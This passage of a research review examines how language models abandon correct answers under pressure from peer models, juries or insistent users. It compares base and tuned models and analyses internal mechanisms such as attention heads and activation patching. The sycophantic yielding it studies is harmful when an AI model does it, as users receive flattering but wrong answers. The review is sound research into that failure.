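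Hussain and Nielbo tried to filter out guesses by keeping only the answers that models had stuck to when one peer gave a wrong answer. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7 per cent of those MMLU answers, compared with 73.4 per cent of the others. Less accurate models still conformed more, with a correlation between accuracy and conformity across models of −0.62, compared with −0.64 before filtering. Guessing therefore explains some of the conformity, but models also abandon answers that they apparently know.

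Zhu and colleagues found that low initial confidence predicted conforming in all four tuned models on MMLU. They found the same for the tuned Llama on PopQA, where they estimated confidence from how consistently the model answered. The model did not stay correct on any PopQA question at every group size, so they counted a question as resistant if the model stayed correct up to a smaller group size.

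Tuning could therefore reduce conformity simply by making a model surer of its answers. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B each answered 200 questions ten times. When answers with similar wording were grouped together, the base model averaged 9.26 groups per question and the tuned model 3.58. Some of the base model's variety is probably in phrasing, because the grouping compared pairs of adjacent words. Still, a model that keeps giving the same answer should be harder for peers to sway. In Yao and colleagues' terms, tuning may have widened the gap that the peers had to overcome without weakening their push. Zhu and colleagues show confidence results only for tuned models, so their data can't settle whether tuning widened the gap or weakened the push.

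### Continuing the list

Models conformed less when Zhu and colleagues summarized the majority's answers in one sentence instead of listing them in full, as the copying explanation predicts. On a question about neural networks, for example, the tuned Llama conformed when it saw the full list but answered correctly when it saw the summary. Adding a participant who gave a different wrong answer also reduced conformity, most clearly in Gemma and Llama. That participant interrupts the repetition but may also make the majority less convincing.

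The effects of tone are harder to explain by copying, because the peers gave the same answer in every tone. Confident peers increased conformity in the tuned models, while hesitant ones reduced it in Gemma and Llama but increased it in Mistral and Qwen. Evidence updating doesn't explain these differences well either, since a doubtful "King's, maybe?" should not be more persuasive than "It should be King's". Hussain and Nielbo found that peers who claimed certainty were less persuasive than peers who only stated an answer, so there may be no general rule about tone.

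Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested whether models conform without a group. They recorded the answers of six tuned models, then asked again after inserting six unattributed lines reading "The answer is B", where B stands for the wrong option the model had found most probable. These lines overturned 66.5 per cent of correct answers, or 57.4 per cent when they were attributed to numbered people. Only asking the model to double-check overturned 10.3 per cent.

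Most of the effect in these models therefore doesn't depend on a visible group, and it may not come from copying either. Rewording each line differently left the rate at 65.9 per cent, so the models were not just continuing a run of identical sentences. In a separate test on two of the models, a single line overturned 91.6 per cent of correct answers and six identical lines overturned 74.7 per cent. If repetition caused the effect, six lines should have overturned more answers than one.

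Hu and Qu suggest that the models treat the inserted text as evidence. In support, they report that asserting a nonexistent option, such as E on a question with options A to D, overturned only 15.2 per cent of correct answers. This support is weaker than it looks because, as they describe their method, they compared only the probabilities of the listed options, so they could not have detected a model copying the E.

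A better test kept the six lines but varied whether they had a short label. The two models abandoned 97 per cent of their correct answers when the lines had no label, and 52 per cent when a label called them an unrelated random string. Copying alone doesn't explain the drop, because the repeated text was the same in both cases. But copying might explain the remaining 52 per cent, which is hard to explain as updating on evidence because a random string isn't evidence for any answer.

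Both of these studies used only tuned models, but copying is most plausible in base models. Yao and colleagues tested four base models, and merely mentioning an option moved all of them towards it. Some of the conformity in Zhu and colleagues' base models is therefore probably a response to the option letter itself, but these results don't show how much.

Recent models seem less prone to copying. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* tests six tuned models from 2026, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on sentences with a missing word, such as one about "the ______ destruction of the rainforest" going ahead despite protests. Each model chooses from four words, first alone and then after other participants have all chosen the same one.

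With ten participants, the group's word gained 49 percentage points on average if it was another word the model often produced unprompted. A word the model had never produced gained 30 points if it was close in meaning to the model's favourite, and almost nothing if it was far in meaning. The group repeated its word just as often in each case, so repetition alone was not enough to produce the larger gains.

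The experiment rules out copying strong enough to override the meaning of the sentence, but it could easily miss a weaker tendency to copy. Suppose that seeing a word repeated multiplies its odds by 20. A probability of 10 per cent would rise to 69 per cent, but a probability of 0.01 per cent would rise only to 0.2 per cent, and the word would probably never appear in a hundred trials.

### Looking inside the model

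The tuned Llama's heavy attention to the repeated answer doesn't show that this attention changed its choice. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested for cause more directly by intervening on attention heads, which move information between tokens. They ran the tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a question with and without a user's false claim, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". In the run with the claim, they then replaced a head's output with its output from the run without the claim. If this moved the model back towards the correct answer, the head had been carrying the user's claim.

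Replacing the output of four heads cut agreement with the false claim to 13.5 per cent on questions where the model had always agreed. Chen and colleagues checked whether the most influential of these early heads were *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. That makes them the obvious mechanism for continuing a list. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads met both of the researchers' criteria for induction, but none of the ten most influential did. The same heads were also involved when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, so there was nothing to copy.

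This is good evidence that a tuned model can adopt someone's answer without simply copying it. The result may not carry over to a unanimous majority, because induction heads have far more to copy from when the prompt contains six identical answers than when it contains one opinion. Chen and colleagues also ran the induction test only on the tuned model.

### Understanding the task

Zhu and colleagues' control with varied wrong answers rules out the dialogue format as the main cause of the tuned Llama's conformity, but it does not rule out copying. They report this control only for the tuned Llama, and the format is more likely to confuse a base model.

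The gap between base and tuned models may therefore partly reflect how well each understands the task. In an invented example, a base model treats 40 per cent of the transcripts as lists to continue and always repeats the peers' letter on those. On the other 60 per cent it answers the question, and conforms 20 per cent of the time. Its overall conformity rate is 52 per cent (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2). A tuned model that continues the list on only 5 per cent of transcripts, but conforms just as often when it answers the question, has a rate of 24 per cent (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2). The rate falls by more than half because the tuned model recognises the question more often, even though it is no less likely to defer when it answers.

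The instruction to answer "based on your knowledge" adds to the problem. Tuned models are trained to follow instructions, so they may resist their peers partly because they are following this one. In that case, their lower conformity would reflect greater obedience to the experimenter.

It would also help to give the base models varied answers. In the example above, the base model would continue a mixed list with a roughly random letter 40 per cent of the time, and its accuracy would fall sharply. If its accuracy stayed about the same instead, misunderstanding would be an unlikely explanation. A test of copying would need a unanimous list unrelated to the question, such as the participants all choosing seat B before the organiser asks anything. If the base model then moved towards option B, it could hardly be treating the others' seats as evidence about neural networks.

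### Results that seem to disagree

Two comparisons of base and tuned models, however, seem to show that tuning makes models more deferential, although neither uses a majority. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) compares four open models before and after tuning, with misinformation in different parts of the prompt. It concludes that tuned models' high susceptibility to misinformation from users is "a direct result of instruction-tuning".

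This conclusion rests on how the placements rank within each model, and Qwen2.5-7B showed a slightly different trend from the others. A placement can move up the ranking even as the model becomes harder to mislead overall. If a base model accepted 70 per cent of false claims from a document and 60 per cent from a user, and its tuned version accepted 20 and 40 per cent, the user would have become the more persuasive of the two sources even though the model accepted fewer of the user's false claims. Tuning may well teach models to give users more weight relative to other sources, and this would be compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that the tuned Llama deferred to users less.

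Chen and colleagues report that tuning amplifies the components that carry a stated opinion. When they repeated their analysis on the base Llama-3.1-8B, seven of the ten most influential early heads were the same as in the tuned model, so at least part of the mechanism existed before tuning. But the tuned model's ten strongest heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

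These effects are fractions of the total shift that the opinion causes, so they can double while the shift shrinks. If the total shift fell from 10 units to 4, each of these heads would contribute an average of 0.46 units instead of 0.51. Chen and colleagues also compared the two versions only on questions where both gave way, so the comparison doesn't show which version gives way more often.

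## Base and tuned models facing a jury of other models

Kumarappan and Mujoo ran the most direct test so far of whether tuning makes models defer to other models. They exposed the base and tuned versions of four models to the same jury of three other models, and compared the two versions only on questions that both could answer alone. By their count, the base version gave way to the jury at least as often as the tuned one in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the abstract of the conference version, they conclude that the vulnerability is "pretrained, not RLHF-induced".

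The experiment is good evidence that models can defer before any tuning. It is much weaker evidence that tuning makes them defer less, because much of the difference between base and tuned models comes from comparisons where the measure or prompt format may not suit a base model.

### The jury and its arguments

The 400 questions come from the humanities part of MMLU and cover US history, world history, government and philosophy. For each one, Kumarappan and Mujoo picked a single wrong option and used it in every condition. They told Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B that this option was correct and asked each for two or three persuasive sentences in its favour. For example, one question asks what Kant considered the only thing good without qualification. The right answer is a good will, but the jury might argue for right action.

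In the main condition, the model under test sees the question and then the three arguments. Each has a juror's name above it and begins by stating the wrong letter. A closing line adds that all three models agree. The prompt ends with "The correct answer is (", which makes the model likely to produce a letter next. The model has no earlier answer to retract.

A question counts only if the model gives the right option a probability above 0.8 without the jury. The tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the study, met this threshold on all 400 questions, presumably because the researchers used that model to choose them.

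The jurors did not always argue for their assigned answer. An AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled all 1,200 arguments and found that 56.5 per cent supported the assigned answer, 26.9 per cent were incoherent and 16.6 per cent supported the right answer. A second judge agreed with only 72 per cent of the labels in a sample of 90, but it also found that about one argument in five supported the right answer.

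When Kumarappan and Mujoo dropped every question with an argument that opened with a wrong letter but supported the right answer, 264 questions remained, and the jury's effect on the tuned Llama rose from 75.75 to 85.23 per cent. The main figures therefore probably understate the effect a competent jury could have. The faulty arguments could also exaggerate the difference between base and tuned models, because a tuned model may respond to the reasoning for the right answer, while a base model may respond only to the wrong letter at the start.

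### What "yield" measures

Kumarappan and Mujoo describe their main measure, *yield*, as the rate at which a model flips from a correct answer to an incorrect one. According to their appendix, however, they calculated it from the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, rather than from its answers.

They first ran the model on the questions without a jury and recorded its activations at layer 25, just before the answer letter. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, then found the directions that best separate the questions whose answer is A from those whose answer is B, C or D. This gives an average position μ for each letter. With the jury present, they checked whether the new activation h was closer to the average for the jury's letter or to the average for the right one:

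yield = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ d(hᵢ, μ_wrong) < d(hᵢ, μ_right) ],

where d is distance, n is the number of questions, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise.

For the tuned Llama under the named jury, the output largely agrees with the yield. The average probability of the right answer fell by 0.764, so the jury clearly changed what the model would have answered.

Yield compares only two letters, so activations that carry no information about the answer will give a yield of about 50 per cent. This weakness matters more for the base models. Kumarappan and Mujoo's chart of base and tuned models marks chance at 25 per cent, which would be right for four letters. They had a similar problem when they removed the closing words of the prompt and read the activations at a different position without recalculating the averages. The yields in all 16 conditions were then between 43.5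 and 48.5 per cent, however strong the pressure. They recognised this as an artefact and recalibrated.

### The comparison in four model families

The comparison uses the named jury and two variants of it. The anonymous jury labels the arguments "Perspective 1" to "Perspective 3" but keeps the closing line about agreement. The assistant-turn version puts the named jury's text in turns that the chat format marks as the model's own earlier replies. The table gives yields in per cent from the study's appendix, base version first and tuned version second. Each model version answers all the questions that it passed alone.

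| Model | Questions kept | Named jury | Anonymous jury | Assistant turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 203 / 400 | 75.9 / 75.8 | 90.6 / 81.0 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 189 / 359 | 58.2 / 87.2 | 73.5 / 56.8 | 96.3 / 100.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 246 / 387 | 56.5 / 15.2 | 50.0 / 24.6 | 56.9 / 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 315 / 384 | 4.8 / 8.3 | 7.6 / 10.7 | 92.1 / 43.2 |

In these figures, the base version yields at least as often as the tuned version in 8 of the 12 pairs. The count of 10 comes from only the questions that both versions passed, where the exceptions are Mistral under the named jury and in assistant turns. Using only these questions therefore changed the result for Qwen under the named and anonymous juries. Under the named jury, the two Qwen versions tied on these questions, both yielding 4.8 per cent of the time.

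Across the 12 pairs in the table, the base models yield 63.5 per cent of the time on average and the tuned models 54.1 per cent. Most of this difference comes from Gemma in all three conditions and from Qwen in assistant turns.

The results for base Gemma are hard to trust because it yields to all three juries 50 to 57 per cent of the time, which is roughly what an uninformative reading would give. Tuned Gemma yields 15 to 49 per cent of the time, so its readings seem to respond to the prompt. Base Gemma may really follow every kind of jury about half the time, but showing this would require a control with an unrelated text of the same length.

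Excluding Gemma and the assistant turns, which have their own problems, leaves six pairs. The base models average 51.8 per cent and the tuned models 53.3 per cent, so these figures show no sign that tuning reduced deference overall.

But an uninformative reading could not produce base Llama's yield of 75.9 per cent, so a model can follow a jury without the developer's later training. The yields also differ far more between families than between the two versions of Llama or of Qwen. Both versions of Llama followed the named jury on about three questions in four, while both versions of Qwen followed it on fewer than one in ten. Something in pretraining evidently has a large effect, although the base models may have picked up some of the habit from chatbot conversations in their training text.

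Base Qwen's results also count against the idea that base models copy whatever letter they see most often. The named jury's prompt contains the wrong letter at least four times, but base Qwen kept the right answer on 95 per cent of the questions.

### Why Mistral is different

Under the named jury, the base Mistral yielded on 58.2 per cent of 189 questions and the tuned Mistral on 87.2 per cent of 359. The margins of error are about 7 and 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 29-point gap. The gap is what we would expect if preference tuning increased deference, and a researcher who tested only Mistral, with only this prompt, would reasonably conclude that it had.

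With the anonymous jury, the order reversed, and the base version yielded 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with 56.8 per cent for the tuned one. Tuning therefore did not make Mistral generally more willing to accept a wrong answer. It seems to have changed how the model responded to some difference between the two prompts.

The tuned Mistral may have responded to the jurors' names, because one of the three jurors is Mistral-7B itself and a tuned model may have learned its own name. But Gemma and Qwen are also jurors, and their tuned versions yielded slightly less to the named jury than to the anonymous one. The prompts also differ in how often they state the wrong letter. Each named juror begins by stating it, while the anonymous perspectives give reasons without the letter, which appears only in the closing line. The tuned Mistral may have responded to this repetition instead of the names.

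A count of 10 out of 12 is not a good summary, because rewriting the prompt reversed the effect of tuning within a single Mistral model. Mistral is, however, only one of the four model families.

### A user, a jury and the model's own turns

Kumarappan and Mujoo tested the tuned Llama under many more conditions. They also trained a linear probe on questions without a jury. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the answer letter from the model's activations. The last column below gives the share of questions on which the probe no longer found the right letter at the final layer.

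| What the tuned Llama saw | Yield (%) | Right letter lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Named jury with deliberately weak arguments | 30.25 | 47.0 |
| Three arguments with no names or claim of agreement | 35.75 | 37.0 |
| One user insisting on the wrong answer | 44.0 | 64.5 |
| Named jury | 75.75 | 81.25 |
| Anonymous jury | 81.0 | 81.75 |
| Named jury in assistant turns | 97.75 | 98.5 |

The jury has more influence than the user on both measures, leading by 32 points on yield but only 17 on the probe. Part of the difference between these two leads may come from questions where the user pushed the model to one of the other wrong options, because yield can miss those shifts.

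The jury's lead over the user also depends on the subject and the model. On calculation-heavy science questions, the yield was 65.5 per cent to the user and 74.5 per cent to the named jury. The tuned Gemma yielded more to the user (51.4 per cent) than to the named jury (15.2 per cent), so the larger effect of a jury on Llama is not a general rule.

The published comparison of base and tuned models covers only the three juries. It omits the condition with an insistent user, which the preference-tuning explanation concerns most directly. The best evidence on how base and tuned models compare under pressure from a user is still Zhu and colleagues' finding that the base Llama-3-8B followed a user's wrong suggestion more often than the tuned version did.

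Argument quality made a large difference when the jury spoke in the user's message. The model yielded to the named jury 75.75 per cent of the time, but this fell to 30.25 per cent when Kumarappan and Mujoo asked the jurors for almost nonsensical reasons, as one would expect if the model was partly weighing what they said. When the nonsensical arguments appeared in assistant turns, the model still yielded 93 per cent of the time.

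Those assistant turns don't cleanly test deference to peers. Each argument carries another model's name, but the chat format presents it as the tested model's own writing. A model that continues its own earlier replies will repeat the jury's answer, whether or not it treats the jurors as other agents.

Much of the jury's effect also occurs without a jury. Kumarappan and Mujoo tried a single sentence, "The correct answer is" followed by the wrong letter, with no arguments or mention of other models. The yield was 64 per cent. The sentence's wording matches the end of the prompt, which makes copying easy. Hu and Qu's unattributed lines had a similarly large effect. Copying probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though, because the yield was only 44 per cent when the insistent user also wrote "the correct answer is" before the wrong letter.

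### One correct juror

The tuned Llama yielded much less when one of the three jurors argued for the right answer. Its yield fell from 75.75 to 5.25 per cent when the jurors were named, from 97.75 to 24.5 per cent when their text appeared in assistant turns, and from 97.75 to 44.25 per cent when it appeared as the output of a software tool.

In a sample of 50 questions, the model's average probability for the right answer also rose, from 0.176 when all three jurors were wrong to 0.842 when one of the three was right. The yield fell to 13.25 per cent even when the dissenting juror gave no argument and only said that it disagreed and gave the right letter.

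Some of this would be correct under Bayes' rule. In the earlier example of independent peers who are each right 70 per cent of the time, three votes for B cut the probability of A from 80 to 3 per cent. If one of the three votes for A instead, the weights on A and B become 12 × 7 = 84 and 7² = 49, and the probability of A falls only to 62 per cent.

Larger juries are harder to explain this way. With five jurors for B and one for A, the same calculation gives A a weight of 84 and B a weight of 7⁵ = 16,807, so A's probability should fall below 1 per cent. Yet the tuned Llama's yield was only 20 per cent in that case, compared with 78 per cent when all six jurors were wrong. Kumarappan and Mujoo describe the model as a detector of unanimity, which fits the results when the jury's answers appear in the user's message. Asch's subjects also resisted much better when a partner gave the right answer.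 But a reasoner who suspected that the five jurors had all made the same mistake would resist too, so the result does not show that the model is imitating people.

The tuned Llama came closer to following the majority when the jurors' answers appeared in assistant turns. Its yield was 6.5 per cent when four jurors split evenly and 60.25 per cent when three of the four were wrong. When the answers appeared in the user's message, its yield with three of four jurors wrong was only 12.75 per cent.

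Soffer and colleagues found that having one correct peer did not reduce conformity on average. They showed 12 tuned models only the answers of seven peers, and conformity was 13.3 per cent when all seven were wrong and 14.1 per cent when one was right. With one correct peer, models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less, but five of the smaller ones conformed more. The small and medium-sized models mostly abandoned the wrong answer only when the correct peers approached a majority.

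Both studies tested the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of models cannot fully explain why their results differ. Kumarappan and Mujoo's prompts contain arguments and, when the jury is unanimous, a line saying so. A dissenting juror makes that line false, and its loss could account for a good part of the drop, since adding it to three anonymous arguments had raised the yield by 45 points. When peers only list letters, there is no such line for a dissenter to make false.

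All of these results come from tuned models. They offer some guidance on how to build a group of agents, but they don't show which stage of training made unanimity so persuasive.

### Where the answer changes inside the model

To find where the jury changes the answer, Kumarappan and Mujoo used *activation patching*, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from a different prompt. A language model of this kind keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it at every layer:

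x_(ℓ+1) = x_ℓ + attention + MLP.

The attention heads produce the first update, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) produces the second by transforming the information already held at the current token.

The researchers ran the model on a question alone and saved its activations. They then ran it with the jury and, at one layer, replaced the activation just before the answer letter with the saved one. The remaining layers ran as usual. If this restores the right answer, the jury had caused the error at that position before the patched layer. If it does not, either later layers reintroduce the jury's influence or the saved activation does not yet encode the right answer.

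The jury lowered the tuned Llama's probability of the right answer by 0.764. Patching at layers 10 to 12 had no effect. Patching at layer 14 raised the probability by 0.289, and at layer 16 by 0.668. From layer 18 onwards, patching restored 96.8 per cent of the loss. Patching attention alone restored 0.230 at layer 14 and 0.547 at layer 17, while patching the MLP alone had no measurable effect. The results for the tuned Mistral were nearly the same.

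The high recovery in the later layers is expected because patching there inserts an activation that already contains the clean answer. The sharp rise between layers 14 and 18 is more informative because it suggests that attention moves the jury's answer to the end of the prompt in those layers.

The model seems to settle on its answer between layers 14 and 19 whether or not anyone is pressing it, so these layers need not be a special mechanism for yielding to peers. On questions with no jury, the researchers' probes could read the right letter about 41 per cent of the time at layer 14 and about 80 per cent at layer 19. Patching an earlier layer may fail simply because the saved activation does not yet contain an answer. On science questions, patching also located the effect of a lone user's insistence in the same layers.

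### What the jury suppresses

Kumarappan and Mujoo then asked whether the jury activates something new or suppresses something already there. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a model that breaks an activation into many features, some of which people can interpret. Some features that were active on ordinary humanities questions weakened under pressure, while others became more active when the model was told that several models agreed.

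In a test on 50 questions, the 100 features that the jury had changed most were set back to their values without the jury, which lowered the probability of the jury's answer by 21.9 percentage points. Restoring only the features that the jury had suppressed had a larger effect (a drop of 15.6 points) than restoring only those it had increased (2.3 points).

However, restoring the features raised the probability of the right answer by only 3.5 points. Most of the probability taken from the jury's answer went to the two other wrong options. The intervention weakened the jury's answer without repairing whatever had made the model right. The researchers also acknowledge that between 4 and 8 of the 31 features they labelled were tied to particular answer letters or subjects, so the term "clean reasoning" may overstate what some of the suppressed features do.

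In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) found that a model can suppress an answer without forgetting it. They tested models on two-step facts. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, for example, a model has to work out that the country is Spain, though nobody in the conversation mentions it. Ni and Zou looked for this unstated step in models that had adopted their peers' wrong answer. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the step was barely detectable when the model could see its own earlier answer. The share of readings with the right step among the model's top 100 words was only 0.03 higher than for an unrelated step. The difference rose to 0.25 when they hid the earlier answer.

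The tuned Llama could thus work out part of the right answer while giving the wrong one. Ni and Zou also tried to read answer letters directly from activations, but this failed completely in a control where they knew the model's own answer differed from the one it gave, so failing to find the right answer in an activation does not show that the model has lost it.

### Whether base models have the same mechanism

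Kumarappan and Mujoo report activation patching for the tuned Llama and the tuned Mistral, but not for any base model. Their claim that the mechanism comes from pretraining rests on the base models' yields and on a comparison of *onset layers*. They find the onset with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which answer the model would give from there. The onset is the first layer at which the wrong answer clearly overtakes the right one and stays ahead for at least three layers.

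In Llama, the switch begins at layer 17 or 18 in the base model and at layer 17 in the tuned one. In Mistral, it begins at layers 18 to 20 in the base model and 18 to 19 in the tuned one. The base and tuned models could switch at similar layers for different reasons. We would expect the layers to match this closely even if tuning had changed how the model responds to peers, because tuning starts from the base model's weights and probably leaves the layers at which a model settles on its answer much the same.

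In Gemma, the onset is at layer 10 in every condition, in both the base and tuned versions. Yet the tuned Gemma yielded to the named jury only 15.2 per cent of the time. In the tuned Llama, by contrast, no condition with a yield rate below 50 per cent had an onset by layer 17. An early onset in a model that mostly resists suggests that the logit lens is detecting something other than a change of answer. The published breakdown gives no onset layers for Qwen.

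Chen and colleagues' study of users' claims provides better evidence of a shared mechanism, since many of the same attention heads were influential in the base and tuned Llama. The obvious next experiment would be to patch the base Llama under the jury's pressure. If the same heads carried the jury's answer in both versions, we could fairly conclude that the tuned model had inherited the mechanism from the base model.

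### Questions that drop out

Comparing the two versions on the same questions avoids the problem that a tuned model answers more hard questions correctly. However, the base Llama had high enough confidence in the answer on only 203 of the 400 questions, and the base Mistral on 189. The matched results therefore describe questions that are easy for the base model, and both versions may resist the jury best on these.

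*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) gives some reason to think that such a filter mostly preserves the ranking of models. It measured how often five multimodal models gave in to a user, first on the questions each had answered correctly on its own, and then only on the questions all five had answered correctly. The rates fell, but the ranking stayed the same in single exchanges and almost the same in longer ones. However, all five were tuned assistants, and a base model may differ from its tuned version in ways that these models do not differ from each other.

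Confidence is one such difference, and the 0.8 threshold does not remove it. In an invented example, the base model gives the right option a probability of 81 per cent and the jury's option 19 per cent, while the tuned model gives them 99 and 1 per cent, so both pass the threshold. If the jury then lowers the log-odds of the right option by 3 in both models, its probability falls to about 17 per cent in the base model and 83 per cent in the tuned one. Only the base model switches, so a lower yield after tuning may again reflect greater confidence alone.

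### Forced answers and small models

The forced ending also makes the models easier to compare, since a base model might otherwise continue the prompt with another question or another juror. But it makes the answers harder to interpret, because a model made to choose a label is not necessarily judging the question. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) asked models for a one-word verdict on whether the writer of an online post was in the wrong, and the base models gave almost the same verdict whatever the post said.

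Kumarappan and Mujoo's filter prevents an extreme version of this, because a model that always chose C would pass only the questions whose answer was C. With a milder preference for one letter, the pool could still include some questions the model guessed correctly.

Without the forced ending, a unanimous jury of four had a smaller effect on the tuned Llama, whose yield was 68 per cent after recalibration, down from 80.25. When the researchers calibrated with 2,000 questions instead of 400, the yield under four wrong jurors fell to 49.25 per cent, while the yield under four correct jurors rose from 8.25 to 38.5 per cent. They think the original 400 questions suit the test better, which is plausible, but the yield is so sensitive to calibration that it is poor evidence of small differences between base and tuned models.

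Letting models reason before they answered halved average conformity in Soffer and colleagues' experiment, from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent. Larger models also conformed less. When models answered without reasoning, only two of the 36 combinations of task and model with at least 27 billion parameters had a conformity rate above 20 per cent, while smaller models' rates ranged much more widely.

Kumarappan and Mujoo tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and gave them no room to reason. They chose this size because many multi-agent systems use small models to save money. Their models' rates of yielding may be realistic for such systems, but are a poor guide to the strongest current models. The models in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* hardly moved towards a group answer far from their own, and a randomly chosen wrong option will often be far from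 a model's own answer.

### Prompt format

Kumarappan and Mujoo say they put every prompt through the model's official chat format, which marks who is speaking with special tokens. Base Qwen yielded 4.8 per cent of the time when the jury spoke in the user's message and 92.1 per cent when nearly the same words appeared in assistant turns. This difference is surprising because base models have not had the later training that teaches an assistant what these roles mean, although some have seen assistant-style text.

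Base Qwen may have learned from such text that an assistant stands by its earlier replies. It may also have continued a pattern, since the same marker came before the wrong answer three times and then appeared again. Kumarappan and Mujoo call Qwen the most informative case because tuning more than halved its yield in assistant turns. But on either reading, the yield could have dropped because tuning made Qwen less likely to repeat what looked like its own replies, which would be little evidence about whether it defers to peers.

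The format can matter more than any difference between base and tuned models in the jury experiment. Ni and Zou changed only whether a model could see its own first answer before three peers contradicted it. Qwen3.5-4B adopted the peers' answer on 8 per cent of questions when it could see its own, and on 89 per cent when the researchers replaced its answer with a note that it had submitted one. For the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the same replacement lowered the rate from 90 to 71 per cent.

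Base models may be especially sensitive to this choice. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model families and found that every base model deferred to a claim in the prompt. But the base models largely did not drop an answer they had already given when the user objected, while every checkpoint with later training showed this behavior. Kumarappan and Mujoo's jury speaks before the model has answered, so their experiment tests the kind of deference that base models already show. If the jury had instead objected to an answer the model had already given, the tuned versions might well have yielded more than the base models.

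## What changes between supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning

Comparing a base model with its finished assistant cannot separate the effect of preference tuning from the effects of the other later training stages, and every pair compared so far has this problem. Meta, Google and Alibaba combined some form of preference tuning with other training for the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 assistants, and released only the base models and the finished assistants. Mistral AI calls its v0.3 assistant a fine-tuned version of the base model and does not say whether it used preference data. That assistant yielded to Kumarappan and Mujoo's named jury 29 points more often than the base model did. If Mistral AI used no preference data, something else caused the rise, but its silence is only weak evidence that it used none, so the result counts neither for nor against preference tuning.

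None of the peer experiments described so far compares checkpoints from just before and just after preference tuning, so direct evidence is missing. Such checkpoints exist for Tülu 3 8B, which is built on the same Llama-3.1-8B base that Kumarappan and Mujoo tested, and for other open model families. Researchers have used these checkpoints to study how models respond to users, which provides indirect evidence about how models respond to peers.

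### Factual questions

*Don't Blame The Preferences* follows SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B from base model to release. For factual questions, it uses SycEval, in which a user disputes an answer the model has already given. The test set had 500 mathematics problems and 500 medical questions, and GPT-5.5 wrote four increasingly forceful rebuttals, from a simple contradiction to one backed by a citation. The table shows how often, in per cent, each checkpoint changed a correct answer to an incorrect one.

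| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

Preference tuning lowered the rate by more than 5 points in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 and raised it by 3.3 points in Olmo 3. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 were tuned with DPO, and SmolLM3 with APO, a closely related method.

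The fall between the base and SFT checkpoints is harder to interpret, because that comparison can also combine the effects of several training stages. SmolLM3 has a midtraining checkpoint between the two, which deferred only 24.5 per cent of the time. SFT therefore more than doubled the rate, even though the SFT checkpoint defers less often than the base model.

The high rates for base models may also include answer changes that had little to do with the user. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) measured how often a model switches answers when the user only remarks that they have been looking at the question again that evening. After this neutral remark, Olmo 3 7B at the end of its first pretraining stage abandoned the answer in the conversation with an average probability of 46 per cent, close to a coin toss. SycEval as used here has no such control,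 so these changes cannot be subtracted from its rates.

Other measurements suggest that base Llama-3.1-8B, the starting point for Tülu 3, is much steadier than its 59 per cent in the table implies. Huang and Cai found that a user's contrary opinion on a factual claim made the model switch only 6 percentage points more often than the neutral remark did, or 13 points in the chat format. Yao and colleagues found that it dropped at most about a fifth of its correct answers when the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The arguments in SycEval's rebuttals may account for much of the difference, and so may the base model's difficulty writing coherent free-form answers.

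### Where the factual studies agree

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compares checkpoints on 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study answers correctly, so that better models aren't tested on harder questions. After each answer, the user objects in one of 11 ways, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", and the researchers average the results.

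In this test, Tülu 3's official DPO checkpoint gave way slightly less often than its SFT checkpoint. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found a drop of 5.8 points, and Yao and colleagues also found that DPO lowered the rate after a bare objection. In their data, the rate fell for both loosely and firmly held answers, so the drop probably wasn't only a side effect of the model becoming more confident.

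Three studies with different questions and different objections found that DPO made Tülu 3 somewhat less likely to abandon a correct answer. This is the best-supported result about a single training stage, and it is evidence against the claim that preference tuning generally makes models give up correct answers when challenged. However, the result covers only one model, trained on one set of preference data.

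The results for Olmo 3 are less consistent. Blank and colleagues found that its rate of giving way rose from 12 per cent after SFT to 32 per cent after DPO, then stayed about the same through RLVR. In SycEval, DPO raised the rate only from 60.5 to 63.8 per cent. The higher starting rate in SycEval left less room for an increase, but this does not explain the difference, because DPO multiplied the odds of giving way by only about 1.2 in SycEval, compared with about 3.5 in the first test (from 12:88 to 32:68).

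The objections may explain more of the difference between the two tests' results. SycEval's rebuttals include an alternative answer and often reasons for it, while many of the objections in the other test contain only the claim that the model is wrong. SFT may already have taught Olmo 3 to give in to rebuttals that include an answer or reasons, and DPO may then have made it give in more often to objections that include neither.

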